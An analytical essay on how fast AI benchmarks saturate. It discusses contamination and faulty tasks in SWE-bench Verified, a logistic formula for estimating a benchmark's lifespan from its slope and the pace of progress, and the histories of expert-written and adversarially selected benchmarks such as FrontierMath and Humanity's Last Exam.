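When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best frontier model scored 0.5% on the semi-private set. That score shows how hard the games were at release, but we can't yet infer from it whether the unusual private set will make the benchmark last longer. A fair test would compare how quickly scores rise on the public and private games, after allowing for the private ones being harder.

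### Replacing the items

LiveBench and LiveCodeBench add new questions over time, so a model is less likely to have seen them in training. LiveCodeBench takes its problems from programming contests, and evaluators can use the contest dates to pick problems newer than a model's training data. Akhtar and colleagues count both benchmarks as saturated, with a saturation index of 0.99 for LiveBench and 0.77 for LiveCodeBench.

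| | LiveBench | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between first and fifth model | 1.1 points | 3.9 points |
| Saturation index | 0.99 | 0.77 |
| Gap in standard errors, counting all 1,000 items | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Index, counting all 1,000 items | 0.70 | Below 0.001 |

The leading models on LiveBench, which has stagnated at about 79%, are hard to tell apart even with the textbook error formula in the last two rows. By the same formula, the best and fifth-best models on LiveCodeBench are nearly three standard errors apart. LiveCodeBench's index is high because the study counts 1,000 items as about 32. LiveBench shows that refreshed tests can stop separating the leaders, but LiveCodeBench is weak evidence for this.

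Scores on LiveCodeBench may still be nearing the maximum. The standard error that Akhtar and colleagues report implies top scores of around 90%. A model that solves 90% of this year's contest problems will probably solve about 90% of next year's if the contests stay equally hard. Replacing the problems removes any advantage from having seen them before, but the new problems will not last much longer than the old ones unless the builder also makes them harder.

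When a new version has harder items, its scores can't be compared directly with the old ones, because 60% on the new version may represent more ability than 80% on the old one. Evaluators have to run some models on both versions to link the scales. Older models may no longer be available, so it helps to test each new version before retiring the last.

Akhtar and colleagues recommend periodic refreshes and rotating hidden subsets. This is sensible advice for keeping scores accurate, but their results do not show how much longer a benchmark lasts when it is refreshed. Measuring that would require testing the same models on two versions of a benchmark, one refreshed and one left unchanged.

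### Repeated scoring

Each score a developer receives reveals some information about the test, even if the test is perfectly hidden. A team that submits many versions of a system and keeps the highest-scoring one will tend to choose a version that was lucky on those particular items.

In theory, selecting the best of many entries can inflate the top score on a private test set by a very large amount. Teams submitted 17,789 entries to ARC Prize 2024, whose private set had 100 puzzles. If every entry had an even chance of solving each puzzle and all outcomes were independent, the average score would be 50%, but the best entry would score about 70% by luck alone. The winning score would then overstate progress by about 20 points.

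Real entries are much more alike. Suppose they all solve the same 45 puzzles, fail the same 45, and differ by luck on only 10. The average is still 50%, but the best possible score is now 55%.

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist who studies benchmarks, helped develop this explanation for why reusing test sets has done less harm than researchers feared. In a 2019 paper, Horia Mania, Hardt and colleagues showed that ImageNet models' predictions agreed far more than their accuracy alone would suggest, and proved that such similarity limits overfitting.

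In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on it, a drop the researchers attributed mainly to slightly harder images. The models' order hardly changed, so the old test set was still good at ranking them after years of repeated use.

The replication is less reassuring about today's language models. The ImageNet researchers had reused a test set to choose between models, whereas a language model may have seen the test questions during training. Similarity between models limits how much a developer can gain by picking versions that scored well by chance, but it does not prevent a model from memorizing answers.

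Competition organisers can limit the harm by using separate hidden sets. In ARC Prize 2025, teams saw scores from one set of 120 tasks during the contest, and a different set of 120 determined the final results. Choosing a version that scored well on the first set by luck would not have helped on the second.

### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 software problems from public code repositories. OpenAI released it in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it 18 months later. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) cites contamination and faulty tests as the reasons.

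To look for contamination, OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe three models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash did so for one task when given only its ID number. At least some of the benchmark was evidently in the models' training data.

OpenAI also audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults, mostly tests that reject correct solutions, in about 82 of them (59.4%). If no model could solve those 82, the highest possible score would be about 84%, only 3 points above the best score at the time, 80.9%.

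Contamination can raise a score above such a ceiling. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, which added 6.2 points to its score. In one of them, the tests required an "edit_only" parameter that was not explicitly specified in the problem. The model's reasoning included the possibility that this parameter had been added in a later version of the software. It could pass because it had information about the real fix.

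The best score had risen by 6 points in the previous six months, about as much as those 31 tasks are worth. Memory may have caused the rise, but the models were also improving. A gain of a few points near the top could therefore come from better programming or better recall, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone.

OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. The same contamination check found far fewer problems in it, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word. Despite this, the benchmark did not last, and the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, according to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

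OpenAI then estimated that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro were broken and withdrew its recommendation. If the other 70% are sound, the best model, which scored 80.3%, must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Some of these had tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. Keeping the tasks private would not have repaired them, and might have made the faults harder for outsiders to notice.

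### Honest scores and extra months

Keeping a test set private seems to matter more for some developers than for others. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis by the team that runs WeirdML, measures how long open models (those whose weights anyone can download) take to match scores that closed models have already reached. Based on about 110 data points from 17 benchmarks, the delay is 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

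One explanation is that developers of open models train more on public test items, or on tasks very like them. Taken at face value, making a test public raises open models' scores by about four months of progress more than it raises closed models' scores. A company that chooses an open model by its scores on public tests could therefore overestimate it considerably.

The four-month figure is rough because the private and public benchmarks contain different tasks. For example, all three benchmarks in the analysis's reasoning category are private, and open models may be weaker at reasoning. Evaluators who run open models through outside hosting companies may also get slightly worse results. Some of the private tests are not fully private, since OpenAI can see most of the original FrontierMath problems.

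The figure is also a poor guide to when the best models will saturate a benchmark, because most of those models are closed. The leading models had gained little from the public items on GSM1k, and scores on ARC-AGI-2 rose quickly even though the test items were hidden. There is therefore much stronger evidence that hiding items makes scores more trustworthy than that it makes a benchmark last longer. Benchmark builders have good reason to hide the items, but they should not count on this adding more than a few months unless the hidden tasks are also hard to practise for.

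## Difficulty at release and the spread of item difficulty

Builders can also make a benchmark last longer by making it harder, if they can afford to, but they need to know how much time the extra difficulty adds. They can estimate this with the S-shaped formula of Ho and colleagues, score = σ(α(C − D)).

### What difficulty and slope measure

A benchmark's difficulty, D, is the model capability, C, needed to score 50%. Data from Epoch AI show how much difficulty can vary between benchmarks. When GPT-4 came out in March 2023, it scored 92% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. In August 2025, 29 months later, GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME but still only 27% on FrontierMath.

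Ho and colleagues estimate all three numbers at once. Their program starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the 1,324 real ones. Models with scores on several benchmarks make it possible to place those benchmarks on one scale, so the researchers left out any model tested on three or fewer. Zero on the scale is the difficulty of WinoGrande. The estimated capability of GPT-4 is 1.60 and that of GPT-5 is 2.65. Frontier capability rose by 0.55 a year, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 0.67.

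Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, the updated version of this fit, now covers 59 benchmarks and 264 models, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The index is scaled so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150, so one unit in the paper equals about 24 points on the index.

The slope, α, depends largely on how much the items differ in difficulty. If models solved every item below their capability and none above it, scores on a set of about equally hard items would jump from near zero to near 100% as models passed that level. Scores would climb gradually if some items were much harder than others. Partial credit can also flatten the curve. WeirdML, for example, scores a model by the accuracy of its machine-learning code, which can improve gradually on a single task.

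### A formula for lifespan

Ho and colleagues describe the slope as a measure of how quickly a benchmark saturates, but they do not turn it into a length of time. The formula below is an inference from their model, not a result in their paper, and it assumes that the frontier improves at a steady rate.

1. Rearranging the score formula gives the capability a model needs for a score of p: C = D + logit(p)/α, where logit(p) = ln(p/(1 − p)).
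2. To raise the best score from p₀ to p₁, capability therefore has to grow by [logit(p₁) − logit(p₀)]/α.
3. If frontier capability grows by g units a year, that takes

years = [logit(p₁) − logit(p₀)] / (αg).

The logits of 10% and 90% are −2.20 and 2.20, a difference of 4.39. At the paper's rate of 0.55 a year, a benchmark with slope α would take 8.0/α years to rise from 10% to 90%. That is 2.0 years for a slope of 4 and 4.0 years for a slope of 2.

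D drops out because the starting score already reflects how hard the benchmark is for current models. Making every item harder lowers p₀ and so lengthens the benchmark's life. On the index, where the frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year, each extra point of difficulty adds about 26 days.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the spacing of the index comes from modelling assumptions, so a ten-point gain need not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. The choice of unit does not affect the lifespan formula, because doubling the unit halves g and doubles α. If the scale is stretched in some places and squeezed in others, however, a steady pace in the past would be a poor guide to the next few years.

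### Two benchmarks of equal difficulty

The paper gives no slopes for individual benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives two on the index scale. WeirdML and ARC-AGI (the first version of the coloured-grid puzzles) both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21.

| | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability needed for 10% | 118 | 135 |
| Capability needed for 90% | 173 | 156 |
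| Distance between them | 55 points | 21 points |
| Time at 14 points a year | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |

At the same difficulty and pace of progress, scores on the benchmark with the gentler slope take 2.6 times as long to rise from 10% to 90%. Epoch AI also notes that a steep curve suggests quick saturation.

ARC-AGI's history fits the formula reasonably well. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, solved 14% of the semi-private puzzles, and the ARC Prize Foundation verified a score of 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025. That rise took just under 18 months, and the formula gives 17. The match is limited evidence for the formula, because Epoch AI fitted the slope to scores on this same benchmark. It also depends on which results count, since an experimental version of o3 had already reached 87.5% in December 2024, at a far higher cost per puzzle.

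AI models took six years to reach 90% on ARC-AGI, which was released in November 2019. For most of that time, frontier models scored little above zero, so the benchmark could not rank them. Its extra difficulty made it last longer mainly by delaying when it became useful.

WeirdML started much higher on its curve. When it came out in January 2025, the frontier was at about 142 on the index, which corresponds to an expected score of 44%. From there the formula gives 2.2 years to 90%, not 3.9. This estimate may be wrong, because Epoch AI notes that some tasks in WeirdML's second version have a maximum score below 100%. Progress on that version also did not speed up along with the general index, so the general pace may be too fast for it.

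### What a wide spread costs

A wide spread of difficulty makes a benchmark last longer but leaves fewer items at any one level. *A benchmark is a sensor* describes this trade-off for a builder with 1,000 questions. Questions of about equal difficulty separate models near that level very well but are useless for models at other levels. Questions that vary widely in difficulty cover a larger range of capability, but the result at each level is noisier.

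The two slopes give a rough estimate of how many more items a wider spread of difficulty requires. A benchmark with WeirdML's slope would need about 2.6 times as many items in total as one with ARC-AGI's slope to have the same number near the middle of its range. It would also last about 2.6 times as long, so the number of items needed per month of use would be roughly the same. Spreading the difficulty mostly determines whether models solve the items all at once or over several years.

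Items that every current model solves don't extend a benchmark's life. A builder who wants a benchmark to last should spread item difficulty upwards from the limit of what current models can solve, but harder items cost more to write and check, and the hardest may not distinguish between models for years.

Scores near the top of a benchmark give a less precise estimate of a model's capability. The same post estimates that a score of 50% on FrontierMath's hardest tier would place a model at 161.6 on the index, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would place it at 176, give or take 4. At the recent pace, the error grows from about three weeks of progress to more than three months. These figures assume the same amount of noise at every score. According to the post, there is less noise near the ends of the scale, so the real loss of precision is probably smaller.

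### How the pace of progress changes the answer

In the formula, doubling g, the pace of progress, halves the time between any two scores. Epoch AI found in September 2026 that the frontier had advanced by 14 index points a year since the first reasoning models, more than double the 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

| Pace | Slope 0.08 | Slope 0.21 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points a year | 9.2 years | 3.5 years |
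| 14 points a year | 3.9 years | 1.5 years |
| 28 points a year | 2.0 years | 9 months |

The arrival of reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. In September 2024 their trend line began 4.7 points above the line for other models, a gap equal to about nine months of progress at the old pace. Suppose a benchmark had been released just before then, with a best score of 10% and a slope of 0.21. Extrapolating the old pace would have given it 42 months to reach 90%. With the jump and the faster pace, the same test set would have had about 14 months.

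The builder could hardly have predicted the change in pace. Ho and colleagues date it to April 2024, before any reasoning model came out, with growth rising from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But they identified it using data through late 2025. Their method also falsely detected an acceleration 38% of the time on average in simulations where progress never sped up.

Estimates of the current pace differ. METR had unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the estimate is hard for outsiders to check.

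Public models show a smaller change. Their best index score rose from 126.5 at the end of February 2024 to 150.3 in early October 2025, about 15 points a year. According to Epoch AI, it had reached 166 by mid-September 2026, a rise of about 17 points a year since October 2025.

When Epoch AI launched the index, it found that each doubling of METR's time horizon corresponded to roughly 5 index points. With the doubling time of 3.6 months reported by Kinniment and colleagues, that would also be about 17 points a year. At that pace, scores on a benchmark with ARC-AGI's slope would rise from 10% to 90% in 15 months.

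For a builder planning a benchmark now, 14 to 17 points a year seems a reasonable central estimate of how fast public models will improve, but the table shows why it would be unwise to rely on it alone. If public models began to improve twice as fast, a benchmark planned to last 18 months would last only nine.

### Forecasting on the day of release

A builder who knows the pace still needs the slope, and a very hard new benchmark gives little information about it. Suppose the best model scores 2% on release day. The same score is compatible with very different futures:

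| Slope | Distance to a score of 50% | Distance to a score of 90% | Time to 90% at 14 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | 19 points | 29 points | 2.1 years |
| 0.08 | 49 points | 76 points | 5.4 years |

Both curves are nearly flat at 2%, so a few early scores are not enough to tell which one the benchmark will follow. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the newest benchmarks are probably somewhat too high, because few models had done well on those benchmarks and most scores lay on the flat part of the curve. If so, a forecast based on those estimates would predict that the benchmarks last longer than they will.

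The formula would have given too long a forecast for ARC-AGI-2. The best models scored 3.0% on its semi-private set in May 2025. Since the puzzles are of the same kind as in the first version, a builder might have assumed the same slope of 14 points a year. The formula would then have predicted that a rise to 72.9% would take 18 months. A system built by Land reached that score in less than nine. It used elaborate search on top of existing models, but single models also improved faster than the formula would have predicted. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% about six months after the 3.0% result, instead of the 12 months the formula would have given.

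OTIS Mock AIME lasted longer than the formula predicts. It came out in December 2024, two days after o1, which could already solve most of its problems. Epoch AI lists scores of 73% for o1 and 6% for GPT-4o, released that May. Those scores and the two models' index values imply a slope of about 0.30. If the index rises 14 points a year, the best score should have passed 90% in under four months. It took nearly eight, until GPT-5 scored 91%.

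The delay came near the top of the scale. By the formula, Grok 4 should have scored about 93% in July 2025, but it scored 84%. A few problems much harder than the rest could produce this shortfall, because a single slope implies that difficulty is spread the same way at the hard end of the test as at the easy end.

Scores near the ceiling are difficult to forecast. Ho and colleagues fitted both an S-shaped curve and a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, and the two matched the data about equally well. But if scores on a benchmark take 18 months to rise from 10% to 90%, the S-shaped curve predicts that they will take another ten months to reach 99%, while the straight line predicts two. Errors in the answer key can also keep scores from ever reaching 99%.

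A builder can improve the forecast before release by testing older and weaker models as well as the best one. If their scores rise steadily from 5% to 40%, the slope is fairly easy to estimate. It is harder to estimate if all the scores are near zero, or if the builder has kept only items that current models fail. The benchmarks that are likely to last longest are therefore among the hardest to forecast.

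### What a single capability number leaves out

A single number can capture much of a model's performance across benchmarks. Epoch AI compared how 17 benchmarks rank models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was 0.79 within a category and still 0.68 across categories. The statistical model fitted by Ho and colleagues explained an average of 71% of the variation in scores on benchmarks with more than 25 results.

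The remaining variation can shift a saturation date by months. In Epoch AI's data, models with index values between 143 and 147 scored from 10% to 20% on FrontierMath. GPT-5 mini scored twice as high as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its index value was two points lower. On a benchmark with a slope like ARC-AGI's, the difference between 10% and 20% corresponds to more than three months of progress.

Models can also do better or worse on a particular benchmark than their general capability predicts. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified. They also found that on GeoBench, which tests whether models can tell where a picture was taken, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's models did better.

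A benchmark saturates when the best models for its kind of task reach the top of its score range, and those models may be ahead of the general frontier. According to Epoch AI, GPT-6 Astra led the general index in September 2026 with 166 and scored 170 on the mathematics version, while Claude Fable 5.1 led the software version with 167. All three versions use the same scale, so a mathematics benchmark should saturate about three and a half months earlier than an estimate based on the general index, and a software benchmark about one month earlier.

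Developers might also concentrate on particular benchmarks. To test this, Ho and colleagues compared benchmarks for which at least one major developer had published a score with those for which none had. Models seemed 0.12 units more capable on the first group, equivalent to two to three months of progress at the rate the paper estimates. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps as large (p-values from 0.10 to 0.37), so the effect may not be real.

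Forecasters could allow for specialities by using several capability scores, each with its own rate of improvement. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* rebuilds the index with four axes, which is a step towards this. But each axis is based on fewer benchmarks, so its trend is noisier.

### How past extrapolations turned out

David Owen ran an early test of such forecasts in *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), extrapolating from the computing power used to train a model instead of its release date. When he extrapolated across a tenfold increase in computing power, his predictions of the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks, were off by an average of 6 percentage points. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, the average error was 18 points.

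The effect of such an error on the predicted date depends on the score at which it occurs. For a benchmark with a slope of 0.21 and a pace of 14 points a year, scores rise by about 6 percentage points a month in the middle of the range, but by only about 2 a month at 90%. A 6-point error therefore shifts the date by about one month in the middle of the range and by nearly three months at 90%. An 18-point error on a single task can make the date almost meaningless.

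In 2025, researchers made a more ambitious forecast for benchmarks that test agents. They first compared six forecasting methods on 38 models. The best method predicted a general capability score from a model's release date, then used that score to predict the benchmark score, much as the lifespan formula does. For early 2026, they projected scores on SWE-bench Verified of 55% for agents with simple scaffolds and 85% for agents whose builders had worked harder to get good results.

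The best published score in February 2026 was 80.9%, 4 points below the higher projection of 85%. Published scores usually come from well-developed agents, so they are not a fair test of the lower projection. The higher projection was a good forecast of the score, but it would have been a poor guide to the benchmark's lifespan, because OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified that same month. Faulty tasks in the test set probably kept legitimate scores just below 85%.

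Others kept using the benchmark. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) still includes SWE-bench Verified results among its milestones for July 2026. A trend in scores cannot show when evaluators will lose confidence in a test, or whether they will all do so at once.

Forecasts of general capability have also had mixed results. Ho and colleagues found that their method, if used in September 2024, would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year. They call that date close to the worst possible starting point, because reasoning models arrived that month.

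In April 2026 Epoch AI compared eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a curve that becomes infinite on a definite date. It fitted each trend to the early data, measured the errors on later models, then added another observation and repeated the test. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, gave the best predictions over six months for three of the four measures of capability. Several accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the results left unclear how fast progress would be.

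The winning method also relied on hindsight that real forecasters lack. Fitting a second line to reasoning models required knowing that they were a new category. Nobody could have drawn that line in mid-2024, and a benchmark builder today does not know when the next one will be needed.

Epoch AI's latest trend, fitted to frontier models released up to June 2026, reaches just under 166 when extended to mid-September, and GPT-6 Astra scored 166. The match is partly due to timing. No public model in the data had beaten Claude Fable 5 since June, and by the start of September the trend was almost three points, or more than two months, ahead of the best score. Because capability rises in steps, a forecast can get the trend right and still miss a saturation date by the time between two releases.

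Epoch AI's own margin of error is wider than that. For a frontier model released on 1 January 2027, the 90% prediction interval runs from 166 to 176. That ten-point range equals more than eight months of progress at the trend's pace, not counting uncertainty about the benchmark itself.

*I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes its author's January 2026 forecast that METR's time horizons would reach somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year, based on their long-run growth. The forecast seemed too low about a month later, when Claude Opus 4.6 was already at around 12 hours. By November, Kinniment and colleagues had measured up to 27 hours, though on a newer set of tasks. If the two sets of tasks are comparable, the forecast was too low, but at a doubling time of 3.6 months the error was only about two months of progress.

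Predictions for single benchmarks have had larger errors. The formula would have predicted that ARC-AGI-2 would take twice as long as it did to reach 72.9%, and that OTIS Mock AIME would take half as long as it did to reach 90%. Owen's errors were three times as large for single tasks as for the average of many. A builder can estimate the general pace of progress from published trends, at least for the next few months, but has to use the test set to work out how that progress will affect scores.

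## Items written by experts or selected because models fail them

Benchmark builders can make a test hard in three main ways. They can ask experts to write questions that most people could not answer, keep only the questions that current models get wrong (adversarial selection), or use problems that nobody has solved yet. All three produce low scores at release, but for different reasons, and the reason affects how soon newer models score well.

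Some benchmarks combine two of these methods. For example, experts wrote the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and its builders sent a question to human reviewers only if leading models had failed it.

### Expert authorship in the study of 60 benchmarks

Akhtar and colleagues found that expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of similar age, and they cite expert curation in their abstract as a factor in resistance to saturation. This is the study's most encouraging result for benchmark builders, but the evidence for it is thin.

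The first difficulty is that the groups differ in age (p = 0.0017). The crowdsourced benchmarks are older on average, and matching benchmarks by age leaves few in each group. The researchers recorded four sources of items (experts, crowd workers, language models and automatic scraping) and used three age bands. If 60 benchmarks were spread evenly across these 12 combinations, each would contain five, so a single benchmark could change a group's saturation rate by 20 percentage points. The joint regression also included curation, but the researchers do not name it among the most consistent effects.

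The study's original hypothesis was about human versus AI authors, not experts versus crowd workers. The fully synthetic benchmarks had low saturation, but they were also recent.

Expert items may also last longer because they are harder. Crowd workers mostly write questions that ordinary people can answer, so their tests start closer to what models can already do. Akhtar and colleagues recorded the best score in each benchmark's original paper but do not list it among the regression's predictors. Adding that score and the date of the model that achieved it would help separate the effect of authorship from that of difficulty.

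The study names ARC-AGI and BIG-Bench Hard as expert-curated benchmarks that remain unsaturated despite long exposure, but this is no longer true of ARC-AGI. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed five leading models with scores between 97.5% and 98.5% on the original version. For a set of 100 puzzles, those scores give a saturation index of 0.97 under the study's formula. The claim may have been right when the researchers collected their data, because the first verified score above 90% came only in December 2025. ARC-AGI is also an odd example of expert difficulty, since ordinary people can solve most of its puzzles.

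BIG-Bench Hard is a doubtful example too. Its builders chose 23 tasks from BIG-Bench, to which hundreds of researchers had contributed, because language models had not yet beaten the average human rater on them. The benchmark therefore reflects adversarial selection as much as expert authorship. Anthropic reported 93.1% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and researchers at Google DeepMind released a harder replacement the following year because models were nearing the maximum score on the original.

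Akhtar and colleagues cite BIG-Bench, Dynabench and a multi-metric evaluation framework as designs that resist saturation. None of the three is among the 60 benchmarks they analysed, and they excluded BIG-Bench because it lacked good leaderboard data. They class MATH-500 and GPQA as expert-written, and both are in the saturated group. Expert authorship may well make a benchmark last longer, but the study provides little evidence of how much longer.

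### Score histories of hard benchmarks

The histories of individual benchmarks show more clearly what happens after release. The table gives each benchmark's best score at or near release and a later score.

| Benchmark | How builders made it hard | First score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Chose wrong answers that fooled a model | 47% (2019) | 95% (March 2023) |
| ANLI, third round | Asked people to write items that fooled a model | 44% (2019) | 67% (2023) |
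| GPQA Diamond | Had experts write items and test each other's | 39% (November 2023) | 96% (September 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Had experts write items, kept those models failed | 13% (early 2025) | 65% with tools (September 2026) |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Had mathematicians write research-level problems | 6% (July 2025) | 98% (September 2026) |

FrontierMath Tier 4 had the lowest first score, but scores on it rose by more than 90 points in about 14 months. Humanity's Last Exam started higher and gained about 52 points in 20 months. The lower first score therefore did not predict which of the two would last longer.

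GPQA owes much of its reputation to how its questions were checked. Greg Burnham explained on the Epoch AI podcast that its builders had several experts review each question and had experts try questions from other fields, so they could tell that the chemistry questions were hard for physicists. Experts with or working towards a PhD score 65%, and skilled non-experts score 34% even with web access, according to Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark Leaderboard*. Such checks help to distinguish questions that need expertise from ones that are badly written. Even so, GPQA did not stay useful indefinitely. The best five models in OpenAI's list now score between 93.7% and 96.0% on the 198 questions of the Diamond version, a difference of four or five questions.

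Humanity's Last Exam still separates some leading models. More than a thousand contributors helped create its 2,500 multiple-choice and short-answer questions. Artificial Analysis measured a best score of 55.5% without tools on the 2,158 questions that need no image. OpenAI lists scores with tools of 65.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 57.2% for its own GPT-6 Astra, a gap of nearly six standard errors on the full exam. But if the exam's faulty answers limit scores to a maximum between 71% and 82%, the best model has only 6 to 17 points left to gain.

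### What happened to FrontierMath

Epoch AI divides FrontierMath into four tiers. The first three range from undergraduate to advanced graduate problems, and the fourth contains research-level problems. When Epoch AI announced the benchmark in November 2024, leading models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that by March 2026, GPT-5.4 Pro had scored 50% on the first three tiers.

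Tier 4 came out later, and on the day it was announced the best model, o4-mini, scored 6.25%, or three of 48 problems, according to the prediction market Manifold's *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath Tier 4*. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems that autumn, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38% the following March. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected version, or 40 of the 41 remaining problems.

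Part of that last jump came from the corrections. Epoch AI fixed 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7. If GPT-5.4 Pro had solved none of those 19, its 18 correct answers would be 62% of the other 29 problems. Models still improved a great deal in six months, but by less than the rise from 38% to 97.6% suggests.

Faulty problems can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* pooled more than a hundred runs of different models on the first three tiers. Together, these runs solved 165 of the 290 problems, and Epoch AI estimated that the share would stay below 70% even with many more runs. The later audit found nothing to correct in about 172 of the 300 problems in those tiers. Models may therefore have been closer to solving all the sound problems than they appeared at the time.

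### Problems with no known solution

A builder who uses unsolved problems does not need to find experts who are better than the models, because people have already tried and failed to solve these problems. Some of the problems may have had little attention, though, and the builder still needs a reliable way to check a solution. Burnham said that the main limit on FrontierMath: Open Problems was finding problems that were unsolved, interesting and verifiable, and that AI was not very good at finding them.

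Such a benchmark does not have a lifespan in the usual sense. Epoch AI retires a problem once an AI or a person solves it, and does not report percentage scores for individual systems, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Some of the problems probably cannot be solved, because often a computer can check only one of the possible answers to a question. For example, a mathematical object with some property is easy to verify if it exists, but a model that correctly concludes that no such object exists has nothing to submit.

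Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* describes how AI solved a conjecture from a 2019 paper whose authors had tried several times to prove it. The problem's contributor had rated it "Moderately Interesting", so the result is better evidence of what AI can do at that level than on the hardest problems. People often work with AI on such problems, and in September 2026 Epoch AI introduced a separate "human + AI" label for cases where the AI was instrumental (*Open Problems*). The benchmark can show that AI has reached a certain level, but it is not designed to rank two models that could both solve the same problem.

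*FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, presents a version that can rank models. Bloom chose 68 problems from 652 open ones associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, with a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, or 3%. Because the set is fixed, later models will be tested on the same problems, but they may also have had access to any solutions published in the meantime.

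A low score on unsolved problems does not guarantee that a benchmark will last either. In November 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, and computer checks confirmed it. If models can prove a conjecture that famous, it is hard to be confident that a list of lesser-known problems will last for years. Unlike other tests, though, such a list yields a new mathematical result each time a problem is solved, so it is useful even as it saturates.

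### What adversarial selection selects

If builders keep only the items that a model fails, that model's first score will be close to zero whatever the items are like, so the low score is weak evidence of how far the items lie beyond the model's general ability. The model fails some items by chance and would pass them on a second attempt. It fails others because of a weakness particular to that model. Only failures that the next models are likely to share will keep scores low for long.

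SWAG, the predecessor of HellaSwag, tested a weakness in models that did not last. Released in August 2018, it asked which of four sentences best continued a description of everyday events. Its builders had used models to find wrong endings that were hard to tell from the real one. In October 2018, Google released BERT, a language model trained in a new way, which scored 86% on SWAG, close to human performance.

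Rowan Zellers and colleagues then built HellaSwag by repeating the process with stronger models. One model wrote wrong endings, another tried to spot them, and the researchers replaced the endings it spotted. BERT scored 47% on HellaSwag, while people scored above 95%. HellaSwag lasted longer than the earlier benchmark, but GPT-4 matched the human score less than four years later.

ANLI tests whether a model can tell if one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Yixin Nie and colleagues asked people to write statements that would fool a model, and kept an item if the model was wrong and other people agreed with the writer. The first round targeted BERT, so BERT scored zero on those test items by construction. RoBERTa, a newer model trained on the same two datasets, scored about 48% on them. The builders targeted RoBERTa in the later rounds, and those items lasted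 longer. In 2023, Google's PaLM 2 still got only about two thirds of the third round right. Adversarial selection can therefore find lasting weaknesses, but a builder cannot tell from the first score whether it has.

Selecting questions that a model fails also favors questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one of these correctly is marked wrong. If builders start with 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and keep only those the model gets "wrong", then wrong keys will probably make up more than 5% of the questions they keep.

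| Share of sound questions the model can answer | Sound questions kept | Faulty questions kept | Faulty share of the benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | 48 | 50 | 51% |

The original error rate is 5% in every row. As models improve, they fail fewer of the sound questions, so faulty ones make up a larger share of those selected. Adversarial selection therefore needs more checking each year to produce a benchmark of the same quality. This may help explain why experts found so many errors in Humanity's Last Exam.

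### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) applies adversarial selection to items that are easy for people. It has 544 questions, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, an original and three variants that test the same skill.

The builders, who work at Google, made the set in several steps:

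1. They wrote new questions between May and June 2026 and ran each one four times on five models. They kept a question if at least one model made at least one mistake.
2. They wrote four variants of each question and kept those that at least one of seven models failed, which gave 315 complete families.
3. Four people answered each original question without tools. The builders dropped 64 families because fewer than three of the four people were right.
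4. They audited the remaining 251 families and dropped another 115 for problems such as ambiguous wording, unfaithful variants and wrong answers.
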